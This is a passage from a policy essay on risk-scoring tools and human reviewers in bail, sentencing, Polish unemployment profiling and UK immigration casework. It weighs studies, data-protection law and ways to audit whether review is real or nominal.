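The result also depends on how much weight each error gets. If an unnecessary cash bail is twice as bad as a missed arrest, the tool does worse than the judge regardless of what the nine would have done. If it is half as bad, the tool could do slightly better or much worse, depending on what they would have done.

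The real results follow this pattern. For new crime, the judge was clearly preferable if an unnecessary cash bail was at least 1.78 times as bad as a signature bond followed by a new arrest. Below that, the data did not show which was better, and the tool was not clearly preferable at any weight. In an October 2024 version of the paper, Ben-Michael and colleagues report thresholds of 1.63 for missed court dates and 0.35 for violent crime. So if someone thinks a violent crime is more than about three times as bad as an unnecessary cash bail, as many people surely do, the trial doesn't establish whether they should prefer the judge.

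There is therefore good evidence that the tool would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail, but whether it would have made more harmful errors overall depends on the weights. The classification also favors cash bail by counting it as correct for anyone who would have been arrested again on a signature bond, even if he pays the bail and commits the same crime. If Griffin and colleagues are right that bail changes the behavior of few people, many of those "correct" decisions prevented no crime.

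The researchers also had Llama 3, an open-weight language model, make the same decisions from the facts that the PSA uses. It too imposed far more unnecessary cash bail than the judge. Llama 3 dates from 2024, so this result is weak evidence about the models available now.

### Why the two studies differ

The studies differ mainly in what they compared the judges with. Angelova and colleagues compared them with the algorithm at the same release rate. The Dane County study compared the judge's decisions with the recommendations as they stood, which called for cash bail in about 36 percent of cases, while the judge set it in 25 percent. A good ranking of defendants with a badly placed cut-off would do well in the first comparison and poorly in the second. Dane County might have got better results from the same scores by setting a higher cut-off for cash bail, though the PSA's weakness there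 makes a large gain unlikely.

The tools differed too. The mid-Atlantic city had developed its own tool using data on local defendants, and that tool predicted misconduct nearly as well as a modern machine-learning model.

Judges in that city also had less information. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes, and prosecutors almost never attended. Judges in Dane County had more chance to learn something at the hearing that the tool had missed. A judge who sees only the facts that went into the score can hardly add new information by overriding it, so a county should look at its own hearings before citing either study.

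The studies don't strictly contradict each other on how good individual judges are, either. Dane County's result is an average for one court, and even in the other city some judges did better than the algorithm.

### Virginia's judges had other aims

Bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city may lawfully consider only the risk of misconduct. A sentencing judge may also consider how much the offender is to blame, so an override that looks like a bad prediction may be deliberate. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that Virginia's judges responded to the state's advisory sentencing score but departed from it in systematic ways that suggest they weighed considerations other than risk.

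Stevenson and Doleac (2019) found that nonviolent offenders who scored just low enough to be recommended for diversion were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those who scored just above the cut-off, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. But judges diverted fewer than half of the people recommended for it. These figures come from a working paper, so they are provisional.

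The clearest pattern in the departures was leniency towards young defendants. Youth counts as a strong sign of future crime in the score, but courts have long treated it as a reason for a lighter sentence because they consider young people less to blame. When the score was advisory, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points and their sentence length by 12 percent, both relative to older defendants. In simulations where judges followed every recommendation, these relative increases were 15 percentage points and 53 percent. Judges' discretion therefore prevented about three-quarters of each increase.

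The score redistributed prison time without reducing the total, so any benefit had to come from better choices about whom to imprison. Those choices should have reduced reoffending, but Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that it fell. Part of the explanation is that judges were lenient towards young defendants, although age is one of the best predictors of reoffending. The researchers also checked whether prison made high-risk people more likely to reoffend, which would have hidden any gain, and found that it made them less likely to do so for up to seven years after sentencing. Reoffending was also hard to predict, and even the researchers' own model explained less than 3 percent of the variation. Judges also seem to have used the score less over time.

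According to the 2024 article, strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for young people. The effect on racial disparities is less certain. Judges in the courts that responded most to the score were more lenient towards high-scoring white defendants than towards Black defendants with the same score, and strict adherence would have ended that difference. But Black defendants had higher scores on average, and in the 2019 simulations full adherence might have slightly increased racial disparities.

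A legislature that wants the savings but not the longer sentences for teenagers could write an exception for young offenders into the rule, though the rule would then predict reoffending less well. It shouldn't rely on judges to override the rule case by case.

### When the recommendation itself distorts the decision

Even if a judge has good information and shares the legislature's aims, a recommendation can make her decisions worse when she faces the penalty for mistaken overrides that McLaughlin and Spiess model. The recommendation then acts as a default, because the penalty discourages her from departing from it.

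Here *p* is again the chance of misconduct and *M* its harm, and *N* is the harm of detaining someone who would have behaved. (Detention counts as a harm here only if it was needless.) Releasing the defendant does less expected harm when

*p* < *N* / (*N* + *M*)

If the tool recommends detention, the judge also expects blame *B* if she releases him and he commits misconduct. She then releases him only when

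*p* < *N* / (*N* + *M* + *B*)

If *N* is 2 and *M* is 3, the right limit is 40 percent. If *B* is 3, her limit drops to 25 percent. She will then detain a defendant whose risk she correctly estimates at 30 percent, even though she would have released him if she didn't face the threat of blame.

In a hypothetical example, the tool narrowly recommends detaining 60 defendants. By combining the recommendation with her own information, the judge can tell which 30 have a 30 percent chance of misconduct and which 30 have a 50 percent chance. Without the recommendation, she would wrongly place ten of the riskier defendants in the safer group. The table gives the expected results.

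| What the judge faces | Released | Needless detentions | Misconduct | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation, no blame | 30 | 15 | 9 | 57 |
| Recommendation, blame for a bad release | 0 | 36 | 0 | 72 |
| No recommendation | 40 | 10 | 14 | 62 |

The recommendation is useful if it only informs the reviewer. If she can be blamed for overriding it, she follows it every time, and the result is worse than with no recommendation. An agency that measured adherence would record 100 percent in the worst of these three arrangements.

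McLaughlin and Spiess propose withholding recommendations in cases where the algorithm is least certain. In the example, losing that information adds 5 units of harm, but withholding the recommendation also removes a distortion that causes 15. Withholding it would have been a mistake if the recommendation had been more informative or the blame lighter. An agency that can't withhold recommendations could reduce how often it gives the one that reviewers follow too readily. The best cut-off for advising a judge therefore generally differs from the best cut-off if the algorithm decided alone.

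The model's conclusion that extra adherence does harm depends on the reviewer and the designer wanting the same thing. Kentucky's judges were far less willing to release people than the legislature was. In that situation, making it harder to override a recommendation of release pushes decisions towards what the legislature wanted, and some over-response may be welcome.

The Dane County trial offers slight support for withholding recommendations from judges. Ben-Michael and colleagues used the trial to estimate when the court should show the judge a recommendation, and found that it should do so only when the scores for missed court dates and new crime were both fairly high and the tool also flagged a risk of violence. Compared with never showing the recommendation, that policy would have avoided about one error in every 100 cases.

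### An experiment with silence as an option

McLaughlin and Spiess tested the idea in an online experiment in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (2024, revised November 2026). Each participant made 25 imaginary hiring decisions. The algorithm could recommend hiring, recommend against it, or make no recommendation, and the researchers randomly varied the rule it used.

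The best results came from a rule designed on the assumption that people follow advice mainly when they are unsure. Participants with that rule did better than participants with no help and better than the best algorithm alone. In a review of 53 studies that McLaughlin and Spiess cite, people assisted by an algorithm outperformed both unassisted people and the algorithm in only 16.

To build recommendations of this kind, an agency needs to know where its reviewers make mistakes as well as which cases turn out badly. If an algorithm is trained only to predict misconduct, much of its advice will concern cases that reviewers already get right.

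The experiment varied what the algorithm recommended but not the burden of overriding it, and participants' mistakes didn't send anyone to jail. It is good evidence that it matters which cases get a recommendation, but it doesn't show how much withholding recommendations would help in court when judges fear blame.

### A first check on an agency's own overrides

An agency that assigns cases by rota can roughly reproduce the judge comparison from its own files. Suppose two judges see similar defendants, all below the tool's cut-off for detention. The first releases 90 of 100 and the second releases 60 of 100, and 12 percent of the defendants released by each judge commit misconduct.

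The figures suggest that the 30 additional people the second judge detained were about as risky as everyone else. About 11 of the defendants the first judge released committed misconduct, compared with about seven of those the second judge released, so roughly four of those 30, or 12 percent, would have done so if released. If the second judge had detained the riskiest people, those she released should have been safer than those the first judge released. Her extra detentions prevented some misconduct, but no more than detaining 30 people at random would have.

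This check needs a few hundred cases per judge, and it works only if the judges impose similar conditions on the people they release. It also finds bad overrides more easily than good ones, because a judge may have lawful aims that the misconduct rate doesn't measure. Before tightening the rule, the agency should read a sample of the second judge's reasons. If she mostly cites missing telephone numbers, the agency can disallow that as a reason to override. If she cites threats to a victim, the agency should check whether the misconduct rate counts the harm she was trying to prevent.

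## Telling a firm rule from review in name only

When reviewers follow 99% of recommendations, this can mean either that the recommendations are nearly always right or that the reviewers have stopped deciding. Under a firm rule, a reviewer who has a good reason to override can realistically do so, and sometimes does. Review exists in name only when she has the formal power to override but would let a recommendation stand even if she thought it was wrong. Kentucky's automatic release program also works without a reviewer, but it does so openly, so anyone who dislikes a result can challenge the conditions for release. When review exists in name only, the agency can answer every complaint by saying that an official made the decision.

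### Three profiles for unemployed people in Poland

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centers had to sort every unemployed person into one of three profiles, which determined what help that person could get. A clerk interviewed the person and filled in a 24-item questionnaire, with the software answering eight of the items from existing records. Each answer scored 0 to 8 points, and a higher total supposedly meant the person was less employable. The table combines the cut-offs from Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* (2020) with the shares from Niklas's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018).

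| Profile | Points | Share of unemployed people | Help available |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–22 | 2% | Mainly job offers, with training or a business subsidy in justified cases |
| II | 23–59 | 65% | Nearly everything the job center offered |
| III | 60–155 | 33% | A few special programs, which job centers rarely ran |

The clerk was in much the same position as a judge who sees a risk level with a recommendation, although the total was not strictly a risk score. Civil servants wrote most of the questionnaire, and the formula did not predict who would find work.

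The clerk could accept the profile without doing anything more, but to change it she had to type a justification, and the software displayed a warning that it recorded all changes. The ministry could then inspect them. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (2018), report that clerks changed only 0.58 percent of profiles in the scheme's first months. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* ("Do algorithms mislead?", 2021), think the rate probably rose later, though it stayed below 4 percent.

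### Why clerks changed so few profiles

Typing a reason takes little work in itself, and doctors in the American antibiotic trial also had to do it, and their prescribing improved. But the Polish clerks had very little time. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people for each clerk. That December the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question that the software hadn't already answered. A justification that took five minutes to write would have nearly doubled the time spent on the case. One understaffed office saw 60 to 70 people a day for about seven minutes each, which is seven or eight hours of interviews.

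The clerks also had little reason to move people out of profile III, because they could see the people in it as rarely as twice a year. One clerk told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that she didn't have to "take care of them". Some of the unemployed may have preferred this profile too, since it gave them free health insurance without a duty to look for work.

Clerks who disagreed with a profile could often avoid an override by choosing answers that produced the profile they wanted. Suppose a man has 57 points before the clerk records his main reason for registering. If she ticks "help getting work", he gets no more points and goes into profile II. If she ticks "obtaining health insurance", he gets four more and goes into profile III. Many people had both reasons, but the form allowed only one. The list of obstacles to finding work left out homelessness, so some clerks recorded "too much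 competition" or "health restrictions" instead, while others made sure homeless people ended up in profile III whatever the automatic score.

The override rate therefore understates how much the clerks decided. But this kind of discretion is harder to check than an override, because the clerk gives no reason and the file shows only an ordinary answer. The ministry advised clerks to hide the answer options from unemployed people. They had no right to appeal against their profiles, and some didn't know they had a profile.

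A low override rate is evidence of nominal review only if reviewers disagreed with more recommendations than they overrode. In 2019, Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues asked one employee at each of 190 job centers what they did when a profile seemed wrong. Eighteen percent said they always corrected it, 40 percent usually did, 9 percent did half the time, 24 percent usually didn't and 9 percent never did.

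These answers suggest that most clerks used their power to correct profiles. If "usually" means three times in four, the average respondent corrected about 59 percent of the profiles that seemed wrong. Since clerks corrected fewer than 4 percent of all profiles, that would mean fewer than 7 percent seemed wrong to them. Yet in a 2016 survey of 327 job centers, 45 percent said profiling did not help them direct assistance better.

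The surveys may measure different things. A clerk could agree that a woman belonged in profile III and still object that the profile offered her nothing, and 54 percent of the job centers called the system too inflexible. Clerks may also have overstated how often they made corrections, or adjusted the answers beforehand so that the profile never seemed wrong. The surveys don't show which explanation matters most, but a third of the respondents admitted that they usually or always left a profile in place when they thought it was mistaken, so for them, at least, review was close to nominal.

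### How the scheme ended

In *The management of assistance intended for the unemployed* (2018), Poland's Constitutional Tribunal held that the legislature could not leave the rules for profiling unemployed people to a ministerial regulation. It gave the government 12 months before the provision lapsed. It also found that the lack of a separate appeal against a profile was constitutional. No court struck down the profiling on the ground that clerks had stopped making the decisions themselves.

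The government abolished the whole scheme in June 2019. Its explanatory memorandum, published by the Sejm, the lower house of parliament, cites the ruling, the 2016 survey, and criticism from the ombudsman, the data protection authority and the state auditor. The memorandum also states that the clerk makes the final decision on the profile. That was true in law, but the memorandum does not show how rarely clerks decided differently from the software.

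### Britain's one-click acceptance

Officials in British immigration enforcement use a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC). It applies rules to Home Office records and recommends which case or action an official should consider next. The tool is meant to save staff time searching for the next case or action, according to a Home Office statement quoted by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator.

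A caseworker who agrees with a recommendation from the Home Office's IPIC tool clicks "accept" and confirms that other systems are up to date, according to training manuals described by Asian Lite (2024). Accepting requires no explanation, but rejecting reportedly does. The Home Office declined to comment on whether this difference favors acceptance. Officials called IPIC a rules-based workflow tool and said that a caseworker reviews every recommendation and must weigh it on its individual merits.

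This reply describes the caseworkers' duty, but not how they carry it out. Polish officials could truthfully have said the same about their clerks. Figures on how often each caseworker rejects a recommendation, and how long each takes to accept one, would be much better evidence.

However, the unequal burden doesn't prove that the review is nominal. Dutch schools also have to give reasons only when they refuse to raise their advice, and they still refuse for 29 percent of eligible pupils. The harm from a quick click on "accept" also depends on what happens next. It does little harm if it only opens a file that somebody later reads in full, but much more if it largely settles what happens to the person. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* (2024) describes IPIC as recommending people for particular immigration decisions or enforcement action, which could fit either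 case.

The campaign group Privacy International submitted its *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* to the ICO on August 18, 2025. It argues that unclear guidance and "design nudges" encourage caseworkers to accept recommendations with little scrutiny, and that some of the resulting decisions may legally count as solely automated. The complaint also covers a tool for reviewing electronic monitoring. Computer Weekly reported that the complaint could lead to a ban on the Home Office's unlawful use of algorithms to recommend whether migrants should be deported. Privacy International's account gives no outcome, so its claims about the caseworkers should be treated as allegations.

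### Where the law draws the line

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based "solely" on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorizes with safeguards. Because it covers only "solely" automated decisions, agencies have an obvious reason to add a reviewer, even one who does very little.

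The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023, in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave them a low score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, it might be that neither company had to answer for the score, since the agency would not count as the decision-maker and the bank wouldn't know how the agency had calculated it.

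On this reasoning, the Polish profile might have counted as the decision, because clerks accepted it so consistently. But "draws strongly" sets no numerical threshold. How often reviewers follow recommendations can't settle the matter alone, so a court would also need to know what they do when a recommendation is wrong.

Britain has since changed its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. The government brought these provisions into force in February 2026. The test makes it harder to rely on a reviewer who merely clicks to approve, but the Act also lets organizations automate most significant decisions if they tell the person and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result.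 Strict limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. An agency with nominal reviewers may therefore do better to admit that its decisions are automated and provide the safeguards.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is more specific about the reviewer. For high-risk systems, which include many used in justice, migration and public benefits, the people responsible for oversight must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and disregard or reverse its output. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them and changing Article 22 of the GDPR to make some automated decisions easier to justify. A drafter will therefore need to check which version is in force. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, argues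 that both laws say too little about the quality of human oversight. For example, neither sets a minimum time per case or protects a reviewer whose manager thinks she overrides too often.

### Can a required reviewer make things worse?

Ben Green thinks legislators put far too much trust in reviewers. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 policy documents, 23 of them proposed or enacted laws, and found two flaws. First, most research suggests people can't reliably do what the policies ask of them, such as noticing when an algorithm is wrong. The second flaw follows from the first. Because a human officially makes the final decision, governments feel free to adopt tools they would otherwise have to defend, and they can blame a low-ranking official when something goes wrong.

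Poland fits the second part of the argument fairly well. The ministry kept the scoring secret until a court ordered its release in 2016. The software looked like mere advice because clerks had the formal power to change a profile. If the law had called the scheme automatic, the ministry would probably have struggled more to explain why nobody could see the rules or appeal.

Green proposes that an agency justify in writing why it needs an algorithm and show evidence that its form of oversight works. The agency could use the algorithm only after the public had reviewed the document and a democratic body had approved it. Green doesn't want governments simply to remove the reviewer and let the algorithm decide.

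The first flaw Green identifies may depend on reviewers' working conditions. More time and better forms will achieve little if people miss errors because they can't help trusting a computer, but an agency can change the conditions if the cause is having five minutes per case and a ministry watching for overrides. *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) found that Polish clerks were reluctant to override the tool even when they were critical of it, and attributes this partly to policy and to how job centers were organized. These clerks could see errors but didn't act on them. *How Context Matters* (2025), also about Poland, adds professional and technological factors to the explanation and notes that earlier research had concentrated on people's cognitive limits.

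A rule is therefore different from the policies Green criticizes if reviewers actually override it and somebody inspects the overrides. Dutch schools refuse many raises, and the education ministry publishes how often. But reviewers may use their discretion badly, as about 90 percent of the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city seem to have done. Real review is better than nominal review only if the overrides are good enough to justify the work, which is close to what Green wants agencies to demonstrate. The main difference is timing, because an agency can't inspect overrides until people are using the tool. A pilot with a fixed end date would meet much of Green's demand.

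### Signs to check

An auditor should begin with what the reviewer is able to do. Wagner et al. (2025) suggest asking what options she has, what information she sees, whether she has enough time, and what accountability and liability she bears. An override must also be able to change the outcome. After ICE stopped its tool from recommending release, officers could still order it, but supervisors overruled them more often.

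Override rates are most informative when the agency breaks them down by reviewer. In the first half-year of Polish profiling, 51.7 percent of clerks changed no profiles. If every clerk had handled 234 cases, with a 0.58 percent chance of changing each profile, about 26 percent would have changed none. The actual share was twice that, so a minority of clerks probably made most of the changes. An auditor should ask the clerks who changed none whether they agreed with every profile or decided that disagreeing wasn't worth the trouble.

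The time spent on a case limits how much review can have happened. If a file takes four minutes to read and a reviewer accepts the recommendation after 30 seconds, she hasn't read it. Average times can mislead, because some cases are easy and a few long reviews can hide many short ones. It is better to compare review times for cases near a cut-off with those for cases far from it. A reviewer who is weighing the facts should usually take longer over a person with 60 points, near the cut-off, than over one with 120.

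Seeded errors test more directly whether reviewers notice mistakes. The agency adds test files to the reviewers' normal work, some with a recommendation that the facts in the file plainly contradict. It should use invented or closed cases, so a missed error harms nobody. For example, each reviewer might get 20 test files, ten with a correct recommendation and ten with a wrong one.

| Reviewer | Wrong recommendations rejected | Correct recommendations rejected | Likely explanation |
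|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | She reads the files and can tell good recommendations from bad |
| B | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | She accepts whatever she sees |
| C | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | She makes her own decisions, but no better than a coin toss |

Reviewer C would look the most independent in a table of override rates. Ten errors are too few to judge one person with confidence, since someone who catches a quarter of all errors would miss all ten about 6 percent of the time. But if ten reviewers miss all 100 errors between them, the office probably catches fewer than 3 percent of errors. Reviewers who recognize the test files and take extra care will do better on the test than in their ordinary work, so a bad result is more conclusive than a good one.

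Finally, the auditor should find out what happens to reviewers who override a recommendation. She can take the last 20 overrides and ask each reviewer how long the override took, who contacted them about it and whether it stood. She should ask the same about 20 accepted recommendations that turned out to be wrong. If reviewers had to explain their overrides to a supervisor but nobody spoke to them about the wrong recommendations they accepted, they have good reason to accept everything, even if their guidance tells them to judge each case on its merits. An agency that can't or won't change this should call the rule automatic, publish its conditions, and have its reviewers handle appeals instead.
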